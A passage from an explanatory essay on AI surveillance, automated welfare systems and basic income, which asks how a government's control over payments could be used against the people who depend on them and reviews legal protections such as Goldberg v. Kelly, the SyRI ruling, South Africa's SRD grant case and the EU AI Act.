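Police buy facial recognition software where they expect trouble, so comparing cities with and without it would be misleading. "AI-tocracy" instead uses the weather, because when people are protesting somewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain affects whether a protest also breaks out in a particular city. Weather favourable to unrest produced less of it where the police had already bought more of the software. A one-standard-deviation increase in the software cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and software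 bought together with cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by other departments, which makes it less likely that well-run cities simply had both more software and less unrest.

Weather is random, but police purchases of software are not, so some other difference between cities could still explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though more clearly significant in some others. The database of unrest is compiled from news reports, which may miss protests in a censored country. The economists say their findings do not imply that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

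They did find that repression helped the industry. Firms that won police contracts after local unrest had released about 49% more software products two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and were three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. Institutions in these countries tend to decline in the same period, though this does not prove that the technology caused the decline.

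The effect on ordinary behaviour may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that constant monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that compliance fades as they get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If so, a government that wants its threats to keep working would have to carry some of them out.

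### Whether welfare software drifts towards control

Dedyaev argues that welfare software routinely shifts from supporting people towards controlling them, and that reversing this shift is rare and expensive. He used 52 documents to rate six American state and county systems on six features at 14 points in time. He considers the most decisive feature to be who bears the consequences of a false positive. In a supportive system, the state helps somebody who did not need it, while in a controlling one, the claimant loses money or has to clear her name.

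He calls the process an institutional ratchet. An agency can count the money it saves and the cheats it catches within a budget year, but it cannot easily count crises that never happened, so budget politics rewards control. New York's labour department introduced fraud detection for unemployment claims during the emergency of 2020 and then made it permanent. The department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked for its basis. His example of a costly reversal is the long fight over MiDAS in Michigan.

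The evidence for a general law is thin. Three of the six systems moved towards control, in Michigan, New York and Illinois, and none moved the other way without outside pressure. If the direction were random, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three moving towards control. Dedyaev also picked each case because it illustrated a part of the ratchet, and he did all the rating himself. The evidence that reversal is costly comes from Michigan alone. When he argues that crises do not explain the drift, he says that MiDAS emerged from the pandemic, although his table correctly dates it to 2013.

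The Illinois system has little in common with MiDAS. It assigns people to a Medicaid health plan if they do not choose one, and they cannot switch after 90 days. This limits their choice, but nobody is accused of anything or loses cover.

Amsterdam and Rotterdam both gave up their fraud models after poor results in the cities' own checks, which counts against the claim that only great outside force can reverse such a system. Dedyaev's narrower conclusion, that the ratchet applies to systems that impose sanctions, have people review the software's output afterwards or not at all, and are increasingly built into people's entitlements by law, is easier to defend. His description fits Michigan well and Robodebt in large part.

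The law can also protect a programme's supportive purpose. Washington State uses a model to help find young people leaving foster care who may become homeless, and its legislature strengthened that purpose in 2018 and 2022, at modest cost.

Dedyaev's "control" does not mean political control. A system can make claimants bear all the consequences of its errors without anyone using it against opponents. But a system that already stops payments without a caseworker gives a later government a high q, and in Dedyaev's account, agencies can acquire such a system without bad intentions.

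### Software that finds people in need

The clearest contrast to MiDAS in Dedyaev's study comes from Los Angeles County. A model built by the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, uses county records of emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions, food aid and arrests to identify people likely to become homeless within 18 months. Staff then telephone them and offer help with rent, debts or car repairs, and six months of support from a case manager. According to Los Angeles County (2025), the average household received $6,469.

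LAist's *This LA County program can prevent homelessness* reports that about one in four of the people the model picks would otherwise become homeless. About three-quarters of the flags are wrong, which would be scandalous if each flag stopped a payment, but here a wrong flag means that the county pays for help somebody could have managed without. Because the county helps four households for each one that would otherwise become homeless, it spends about $26,000 per correct flag. The county sees a great deal about these people, so p is high, but the programme has no power to cut anything, so q is zero and there is no threat.

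The early results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* compares 335 people who enrolled in the pilot with 1,285 who were on the same high-risk list but did not. Those who enrolled were 71% less likely to use street outreach or temporary housing in the next 18 months. The comparison adjusts for recorded differences, but people who answer the phone and accept help may be coping better than those whose numbers no longer work. The lab's director told LAist that 90% of people complete the programme and are still housed. If a quarter would have lost their homes without help, about 75% would have stayed housed anyway, though the 90% and the quarter may not cover the same period. A randomised trial should provide stronger evidence in 2027.

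Staff struggle to get people to believe them. In the past, only about 21% of those they called enrolled, and many suspected a scam. Armando Carrillo, who had lost his job as an after-school tutor, answered the call only because he swiped the wrong way on his phone. He accepted once the county confirmed its offer by letter, and the programme helped him with rent and debts while he found new work. Callers now avoid the word "homeless" because it frightens people.

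The police, or an agency looking for reasons to refuse benefits, could also use the same records, which join psychiatric admissions to arrests. Dedyaev credits the county's design with preventing such uses so far, since staff make the decisions and no law ties the score to anyone's entitlements, but a later county government could change that design.

Most people who miss out on benefits are easier to find than those at risk of homelessness. The OECD's *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* says that means-tested benefits usually don't reach everyone who qualifies, and that AI could help by telling people they are eligible. It also warns that the same tools may be systematically biased when judging eligibility. An agency can limit the damage by using the tools only to invite claims, never to refuse them.

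Claimants may also get software of their own. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. An agent could fill in forms, watch deadlines and look for benefits its user had never heard of. In Nebraska, most people who lost Medicaid at renewal had failed to send information, so an agent that uploaded payslips on time might have kept many of them insured. Sharp and colleagues also worry that governments will start to design services around agents and leave behind people without them. People with few other resources would depend most on their agents and suffer most when the service broke down.

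An AI agent can prove that a claimant worked 80 hours, but it cannot meet an unwritten political condition or win an appeal decided by the officials who impose it. If the agent had to work through a platform like Patria, it would also give the government a record of everything she had asked for.

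## Incomes when most people depend on a public payment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that workers have received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century. If AI takes over enough of the work, that share will fall, and people without savings will have to live on whatever the government sends them. They would then find it much harder to defy an official who threatened to stop the payment.

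Falling wages would also change where governments get their money. As Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out, the traditional tax base erodes when labour's share of income shrinks. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce the pair's formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

highest labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how readily taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, 18% when they receive 20%, and just under 5% when they receive 5%. As the workers' share falls, the government would have to tax companies, capital or spending instead. A sales tax on someone who lives on a public payment only returns the government's own money, so she would no longer help to fund the state.

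Most people have not yet lost their wages to AI, and nobody knows whether they will. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that there is a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses, whatever companies and governments do to prevent them.

### Proposals in 2026

Amodei wants governments to slow job losses first, for example by insuring people against having to take a worse-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects a significant part of the workforce to need long-term income support. This could be a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody regardless of means or conduct, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

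Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its advice to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it suggests giving more people investment accounts that the government helps to fund, and allowing those accounts to hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance. It turns to basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity only at unprecedented levels of unemployment, where the company says it is less sure of the answers. The middle stage deserves more attention than it gets, because unemployment insurance usually comes with conditions on recipients' conduct, and millions more people would have to meet them.

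Elon Musk prefers the phrase "universal high income". *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes his view that federal cheques are the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Musk repeated the phrase at the White House in September, though *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also expected jobs to evolve rather than disappear. Sam Altman of OpenAI has become less keen on cash payments. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he now thinks fixed payments will not be enough by themselves and wants citizens to own part of the wealth that AI creates, perhaps through a public fund.

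US Senator Bernie Sanders has written such a fund into a bill. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which Sanders estimates would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion under an independent commission. The commission could also block company decisions that hurt the public (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). A 5% annual payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. Unless the fund paid out more, that would leave almost nothing for the housing and other public needs mentioned in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). Nobody can live on $1,000 a year, so the payment would give officials little hold over anyone.

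Donald Trump has been vaguer, saying in June that he would meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*).

Google DeepMind has published a research paper and an essay, both called *Economic Policy for AGI*, where AGI means AI that can do more or less any work a person can. The paper assesses 24 measures and favours a negative income tax, in which the state tops up low incomes and reduces the top-up as earnings rise. In the essay, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies partly by how much agency and democratic power they would leave people. A negative income tax has a drawback on that test, because the government has to know everyone's current income to pay it, which brings back data matching and demands that people repay overpayments.

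In a separate part of his essay, on the danger of an overpowerful state, Amodei proposes that anyone facing hostile action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. A claimant whose income had just stopped would be an obvious candidate for that access.

### The single provider

Leon Trotsky, by then in exile, wrote in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) that opposition means slow starvation where the state is the only employer. The Soviet constitution declared that whoever did not work would not eat. Trotsky thought that in practice the rule had become "who does not obey shall not eat", because a person who fell out with the party could lose her job and, often, the flat that came with it.

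The economist Friedrich Hayek disagreed with Trotsky about most things, but he put Trotsky's passage at the head of a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek argued that in a competitive economy, if one employer or shopkeeper turns someone away, she can go to another, whereas a monopolist has her at his mercy. He was worried about a state that directed the whole economy. He did not object to a rich society guaranteeing everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and later in life he supported a minimum income. These views are consistent as long as most people have other income. If wages disappeared, the state that paid the guaranteed minimum would become the single provider he warned about.

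*The UBI dystopia*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that voters will not let a basic income stay universal. A populist politician need only ask whether terrorists, sex offenders, draft dodgers, billionaires or people who join unpopular protests will receive it. The post's guess is that over 70% of readers would agree to at least one exception. Once there are exceptions, the government, an official acting unlawfully or a corrupt clerk could coerce people who depend on the payment.

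Commenters objected that a basic income with exceptions is not a basic income. The writer replied that the post was about whatever policy governments end up calling a basic income, which will probably grow out of existing welfare offices and inherit their staff, computers and attitudes. That is a reasonable answer, but it turns the argument into a prediction about politics.

### A state that can do without its people

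Trotsky and the LessWrong writer explain how a government could use its control over payments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest why a government that now looks after its people might stop wanting to.

One argument is that states need people for more than votes. Citizens pay taxes, serve as soldiers, staff offices and mostly obey the law without being forced to, so a ruler who wants a strong country has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. AI could generate the revenue and do much of the policing and most of the clerical work. Elections might go on as before, but rulers would have less reason beyond winning them to look after citizens. Machines under firm control would also carry out orders that soldiers and police officers can refuse.

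Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably in such a world, on a basic income or on investments. They call this "relative disempowerment", because people would grow richer while losing influence. In their worse scenario, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their people. Citizens who pay little tax have less of a claim on the government, and the government can buy the loyalty of the people whose support it needs. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data on 113 countries, that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period, some from the nineteenth century, and concluded in 2011 that growing resource income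 had not made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Resource money may help an autocracy survive, but the evidence that it destroys an established democracy is weak.

Rentier states often treat their citizens generously, too. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king promised about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he needed to avoid a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI surveillance could remove this reason for generosity as well. Xu's study of Chinese counties gives them some support, since it found that welfare spending grew more slowly once the police had better databases.

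Kuwait shows how such a state can use its benefits against critics. Citizens there have free health care, help with housing and, in most cases, a government job. In July 2014 the cabinet took away the citizenship of several people, including the owner of a newspaper and television station that had given the opposition a voice. They lost their benefits along with their citizenship, even though the welfare rules set no political conditions.

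All this assumes that citizens do not resist. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* quotes Miranda Bogen of the Centre for Technology and Democracy, who expects popular resistance to disrupt any direct path to such a future. People whose jobs are disappearing would still have votes, savings and some power to strike for years, and could use them to demand better terms. They may get better terms if they make these demands early.

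### Whether a universal payment would stay universal

The United States came close to testing this in 2020, when Congress sent up to $1,200 to most adults during the pandemic. The law left out citizens who filed taxes jointly with a spouse lacking a Social Security number, mostly people married to immigrants. Congress reversed this exclusion at the end of the year. The law did not exclude prisoners, but the tax authority told them to return the money until a federal judge in California ordered the agency to pay them. In March 2021, a Senate amendment to exclude prisoners from another round of payments failed by 49 votes to 50.

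Since 2016, Australia has withheld some family payments from parents who refuse to vaccinate their children. A commenter on the LessWrong post cited Germany's 2023 welfare reform as a step towards basic income, but the coalition that took office there in 2025 agreed to replace that reform with a stricter one, under which people who repeatedly refuse work can lose their whole payment.

Excluding the rich from a public payment is just as popular and looks harmless, but it requires the state to know what everyone earns. In 2024 Britain's new Labour government limited a winter fuel payment, which had gone to nearly every pensioner, to those on means-tested benefits. About ten million people lost it. After a strong backlash, ministers restored it within a year to pensioners with incomes up to £35,000.

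A payment can also lose value while everyone still receives it. In December 2010 Iran began paying almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, to make up for cuts in fuel subsidies. The government later removed some better-off households, but inflation did much more damage, and within ten years the payment had lost most of its purchasing power.

Old-age pensions are the best evidence on the other side. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed to Social Security, the American state pension. It requires a work record and an age of at least 62, and age has to be checked only once. Nearly everyone expects to collect it one day, and older people vote in large numbers. The same commenter called Social Security's disability system "very bad". Disabled people are a smaller group, and most voters do not expect to become disabled.

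Even a pension can be withdrawn on political grounds. In 1956 the United States deported Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian who had lived in the country since 1913 and had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. A 1954 law then ended his pension, and the Supreme Court upheld the termination five to four.

The first step of the argument is therefore partly right. Exclusions appear and tend to affect prisoners, foreigners and others with few defenders. But a payment that most voters receive, or expect to receive, has usually kept its broad core for decades. If AI eliminated most wages, recipients would be the majority, and a politician could no longer set hard-working taxpayers against them so easily.

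### Whether dependence leads to coercion

The Australian abuses in the LessWrong post include Robodebt, the Cashless Debit Card and penalties under conduct conditions. These are errors and harsh policies, and most were aimed at unemployed or poor people in general. The writer was surprised to find, after an hour of searching, nobody who had lost a payment merely for holding extreme political views. The post adds that attending protests may be a different matter. In October 2019 Peter Dutton, then Australia's home affairs minister, supported cutting climate protesters' benefits.

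Many people already depend on a single public payer without having to obey it. The US Social Security Administration estimates that 12% of older men and 15% of older women receiving Social Security get at least 90% of their income from it. Nobody has shown that the government uses this dependence to influence how they vote. Dependence makes a threat stronger, but someone still has to find out what a recipient did, decide to punish them and get away with it.

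The software makes it easy to decide whom to punish and to carry out the punishment. In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to Social Security's file of dead people. Anyone in that file has trouble working legally, keeping a bank account or drawing benefits, and officials hoped that these people would leave the country. The administration was enforcing immigration policy, not punishing opinions, but it did so without a new benefits law or any change to eligibility conditions. A universal basic income would also need a record of deaths, which could be used in the same way.

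An unconditional payment would make such reprisals easier to spot. An agency that checks income, job searches and household members can give dozens of reasons for stopping a payment. If it checked only whether recipients were alive and living in the country, it would have two, and a recipient could refute both by going to the office with a passport.

The food cut in Leflore County failed because people elsewhere had food to send. That protection would weaken if nearly everyone lived on the same payment, because a family that lost it would have fewer relatives, churches and strangers with money to spare. Owners of AI companies would still have plenty, so what happened to the family might depend on whether any of them took its side.

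Basic income trials cannot settle any of this. Liu notes in *Beyond Redistribution* that they mostly measure how the money affects recipients' behaviour and mental health, especially their willingness to work. In the best-known American trial, OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. It asked them only to answer surveys, and most had other income.

### Freedom to refuse

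Philosophers who support basic income see people without one, rather than its recipients, as dependent. Philippe Van Parijs argued in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that freedom requires both the legal right and the means to do what one might want to do, and that everyone should therefore receive the highest unconditional income the economy can sustain, including people who would rather surf than work. Karl Widerquist's *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013) bases the same case on the power to say no. Someone with no land or savings has to work for people who have them, on their terms, and a secure income lets her refuse a bad offer.

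Wages do not necessarily make people independent. A worker whose boss can dismiss her at any time also lives under a threat, as does a wife who cannot afford to leave her husband. Existing welfare systems add a caseworker who can stop someone's payments. An unconditional payment would weaken all of these threats, which is why several commenters on the LessWrong post thought its Australian examples were an argument for basic income.

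Widerquist's worker can refuse her boss because her income comes from someone else, but that income does not help her refuse the government that pays it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defined freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, even if that power is never used. On his account, the slave of a kindly master is still unfree because the master may change his mind. Pettit has defended a basic income as protection against employers and spouses, and he holds the state to the same standard. A basic income that an official could stop at will would therefore leave recipients subject to the state's arbitrary power instead of that of employers and spouses, even if no official ever stopped it.

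Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *AI, universal basic income, and power*, objects that AI executives who promote basic income cast recipients as passive beneficiaries and leave the owners in charge. Liu adds that if the state promises to look after displaced workers, companies can automate more aggressively. Both complain that recipients would have no say over the technology that produced the money, though neither denies that the money would help people.

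### Who can stop the payment, and how fast

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, starts from that complaint. It ranks proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the machines and companies that generate the income. The lowest-ranked is a world in which rich owners give money away because other rich owners expect it of them. Basic income ranks next, followed by a sovereign wealth fund (investments that the state owns, with dividends for citizens) and then universal basic capital, in which each citizen owns shares outright. The highest-ranked idea, which is deliberately extreme, would also give citizens a device that can shut down some of the equipment they own. They could then "strike" by switching off capital, as workers now withdraw their labour.

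The ranking is less informative about how easily somebody could cut off one person's payment. The last two columns below are an attempt to assess this, assuming officials use powers like those they have already used elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who controls the capital | Who could stop one person's money | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Wealthy owners | The donor | At will |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, under laws that citizens vote on | The agency that pays it | By the next payday |
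| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The agency that pays the dividend | By the next dividend |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | A bank or broker, on official orders | Within days |
| Universal basic capital with shutdown devices | Each citizen, directly | A bank or broker, on official orders | Within days, but owners could retaliate |

A sovereign wealth fund ranks above basic income on Trammell and Ho's scale, but a single agency still sends out the money. An annual dividend like Alaska's gives that agency fewer chances to stop a payment, though each missed payment is a larger loss. Personally owned shares differ more from basic income because a company can cut its dividend only for every shareholder at once, so its directors cannot punish one citizen for a protest. She is still vulnerable through the account that holds her shares. Canada's banks froze protesters' accounts within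 days of an order, and they would have frozen a share account just as readily.

Trammell and Ho mention other details that would concentrate control again. The state might restrict the sale of shares to keep people from ending up with nothing, which would require a register of who owns what. Managing investments may also be much cheaper on a large scale, in which case millions of small owners would share one manager. Shutdown devices are dangerous if the equipment runs a power station or a hospital, and a government determined to silence people would try to disable the devices first.

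They also take seriously the strongest objection to their ranking, which is that every developed country already makes large transfers to old, disabled and destitute people whose labour the market does not value highly, and "no law of nature" prevents this from continuing. The political arrangement behind those transfers has lasted for generations, but it developed in economies that needed most adults to work, and most of today's pensioners paid in for decades before they drew anything out. Their treatment is good evidence about the next ten years of a changing labour market, but weaker evidence about a world in which hardly anyone has ever had a job.

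People are also a long way from owning enough capital to replace their wages. At a 4% annual payout, an income of $20,000 a year requires $500,000 of capital. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $170 trillion, about as much as American households own today. Unless AI made the country far richer first, people who lost their wages would live mostly on a cash payment that an agency could stop before the next one was due.

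## Legal protections and how well they have worked

American law has limited sudden cut-offs since 1970, when the Supreme Court ruled that people on welfare must get a hearing before their payments stop. The idea came partly from Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale. In "The New Property" (1964), he pointed out that more and more Americans depended on things the government handed out, such as benefits, licences, contracts and public jobs. Courts protected a house as property but treated a pension as a favour that officials could withdraw. Reich compared this to feudalism, in which a tenant held land only while he stayed loyal to his lord. One of his examples was Ephram Nestor, a former Communist whose pension the Supreme Court had let Congress take away.

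### A hearing before the money stops

John Kelly, a disabled man in New York, lost his welfare payments after he left a hotel where his caseworker had told him to live. Angela Velez, a single parent of four, lost her benefits without warning and then lost her home, according to Hearing Voices' *Your Constitutional Rights!*. They and other claimants sued in 1968. New York let people object in writing before it stopped their payments, but it offered a full hearing only afterward.

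Two years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that this was inadequate. The Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the majority, citing Reich, held that this protection covers benefits to which a statute entitles people. Before stopping them, an agency must tell the recipient why and let her challenge hostile witnesses and argue her case in person. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. Justice William Brennan thought written objections were unrealistic for people with little schooling, which applies equally to a portal that accepts only uploaded documents. His main reason, quoted in Infoplease's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)*, was that stopping aid during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits".

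Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that states would respond by investigating people for longer before paying them anything. He had a point, because the ruling protects people who already receive a benefit much better than people applying for one. In 1976 the Court limited the ruling by holding that disability benefits could stop before a hearing. It weighed the claimant's interest and the risk of a mistake against the cost to the government, and reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty. *Goldberg* also does not stop a legislature from abolishing a benefit or tightening the conditions for everyone.

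Claimants have still used the ruling against automated systems. In 2007 Indiana handed much of its welfare administration to an IBM-led group of companies, and many people then received refusals that blamed them for "failure to cooperate". Often a document had gone missing, but the notice did not say which one. Claimants sued in 2008, and in 2012 the state's Supreme Court held that such notices violated due process. The plaintiffs against Michigan's MiDAS relied on the same guarantee.

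### Benefits in exchange for rights

A hearing can establish whether a claimant broke a rule, but it doesn't help her if the rule itself demands political obedience. American courts deal with such rules through the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit.

In 1958 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian rule that gave veterans a tax exemption only if they declared that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court objected that the rule made veterans prove their speech was lawful. In 1963 it ruled for Adell Sherbert, a mill worker in South Carolina whose church forbade work on Saturdays. The state had refused her unemployment benefits because she would not take a job that required it. Florida later made applicants for cash assistance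 take a drug test. A federal judge blocked the rule in October 2011, less than four months after it began, because it forced people to accept a search without grounds for suspicion. An appeals court agreed in 2014.

The Court has also accepted some conditions that put people under real pressure. In 1971 it allowed New York to cut off Barbara James's benefits because she would not let a caseworker inspect her Bronx home, where she lived with her child. In 1988 it upheld a law that denies food stamps to households that become poor because a member is on strike. The majority reasoned that Congress was only declining to subsidise strikes, though for a striker with children to feed the effect may be the same as a penalty.

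A written loyalty test would almost certainly fail in an American court today, but an unwritten one is harder to challenge. Since a 1977 case about a teacher, people who claim the government retaliated against them for their speech have had to show that the speech was a motivating factor in its decision. The government still wins if it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. An agency can often find a late form or an unreported gift to cite instead, and a hearing about the form may never address the motive.

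### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

SyRI (short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*) combined data from Dutch public bodies to look for benefit and tax fraud. The bodies taking part in a project, which could include the tax office, the police and city councils, chose risk indicators and sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. An indicator might be that two people who claimed to live apart seemed to share a home, or that someone on benefits owned several garages. The bureau replaced names with codes, compared the data with the indicators, and restored the identities of anyone who looked suspicious. The social affairs ministry examined their files and reported people worth investigating.

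In 2014, the Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State both warned that the plans for SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, barely limited what data it could use. The government largely ignored them, and parliament passed the legislation without debate. Six organisations, including a large trade union, sued in March 2018. The state would not tell even the judges which indicators the system used or how the software compared them (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*).

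The district court in The Hague ruled against the state in February 2020. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to strike a fair balance with its aim. The court found that SyRI failed this test mainly because nobody outside the government could check it. The law did not say which facts justified treating someone as a higher risk, and people never learned that the system had processed their data. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, which left almost nothing out. The court also saw a danger of bias, since the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

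The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended about two years after the lawsuit began. That was faster than in the other cases here, but SyRI had never found much fraud, so the state lost little by giving it up. The ruling applied only to SyRI. Rotterdam went on scoring its benefit recipients until 2021, and the childcare scandal unfolded separately. The court also declined to decide whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision under EU law. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that a similar system could survive a legal challenge if the state were more open about it. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies. One legal scholar had called an early draft of it old wine in new bottles.

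### South Africa's automated checks

South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must extend over time as far as its resources allow. Claimants have used that right to challenge how an entire automated system decides who is poor.

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief for working-age adults. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with no more than R624 a month to live on. Since April 2022 they have had to apply online. Software then looks for them in government databases and checks their bank accounts. If more than the limit arrived in an account during the month, the software treated it as income, even if it was a loan or belonged to a relative. If the database and bank checks conflicted, officials relied on the bank check. Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit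 new evidence.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, partly because of the software and partly because the new regulations set a lower income limit, which the government later raised after another lawsuit. Researchers at the University of Cape Town provided better evidence of wrongful refusals, estimating in 2021 that out-of-date data was excluding about 35% of the people who qualified.

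The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled for them on most points in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He struck down the online-only rule, the ban on new evidence in appeals and both automated checks. He held that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, so a single deposit from a cousin did not count. All sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it absurd to expect applicants to correct the government's records. He also ordered the government to produce plans for paying approved applicants on time and for raising the grant, which had lost value to inflation.

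The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for 10.5 million, and Twala concluded that it had kept the barriers in place to save money. If he is right, the government presented a harsh policy as fraud control. The Treasury replied that no other method proved income as reliably as a bank check, and that without one the state would pay millions of people who did not need help.

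GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was so complex and serious. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order, so applicants have benefited little from their victory. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that judges at the hearing on 25 August 2026 asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury must have assumed a larger grant or more recipients.

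Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the claimants told the court that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that officials rejected 99% of appeals. The rejection rate would be high under any system that reruns the same check on the same data, so it is weak evidence of how many of those people qualified. On 25 November, more than three years after the case began, the court had still not ruled. The case has also delayed a permanent replacement for the grant. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment before taking the policy further.

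Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves but need monitoring. The software in this case made simple comparisons, so a clerk following the same rule would have made the same mistakes, as with Robodebt.

### European rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, as stopping a benefit does. But a member state can authorise automated decisions by law if it adds suitable safeguards. An agency might also be able to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve each case, because the decision would then no longer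 be "solely" automated.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives the score draws strongly on it. A benefit agency whose staff routinely follow a risk score would face the same argument.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on a system's risk. It classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such benefits. An agency using one will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, register it, tell people that it is in use and assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Authorities that already use such systems have until August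 2030, unless they change the design significantly before then.

The EU AI Act's ban on some forms of social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI that rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from claimants' behaviour on social media.

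The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring would cover a government that used a model to score claimants' posts and protests and then cut the benefits of the lowest scorers. It would probably not cover most of the political conditions that governments have placed on welfare so far. The Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so the ban would not apply to a program that stopped payments to everyone on a list of protesters, or to income averaging of the kind Robodebt used. Nor would it apply to a committee member who withheld a food box. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes, and a government could describe its opponents as a security threat. Member states decide whether their own public bodies can be fined.

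The GDPR covers some of these gaps because it applies whatever software an agency uses. It generally forbids processing data that reveals political opinions, so an agency's list of protesters could be illegal even if it were kept on paper. This ban also has exceptions, including one for substantial public interest laid down in law.

### Why reviewers approve what the software suggests

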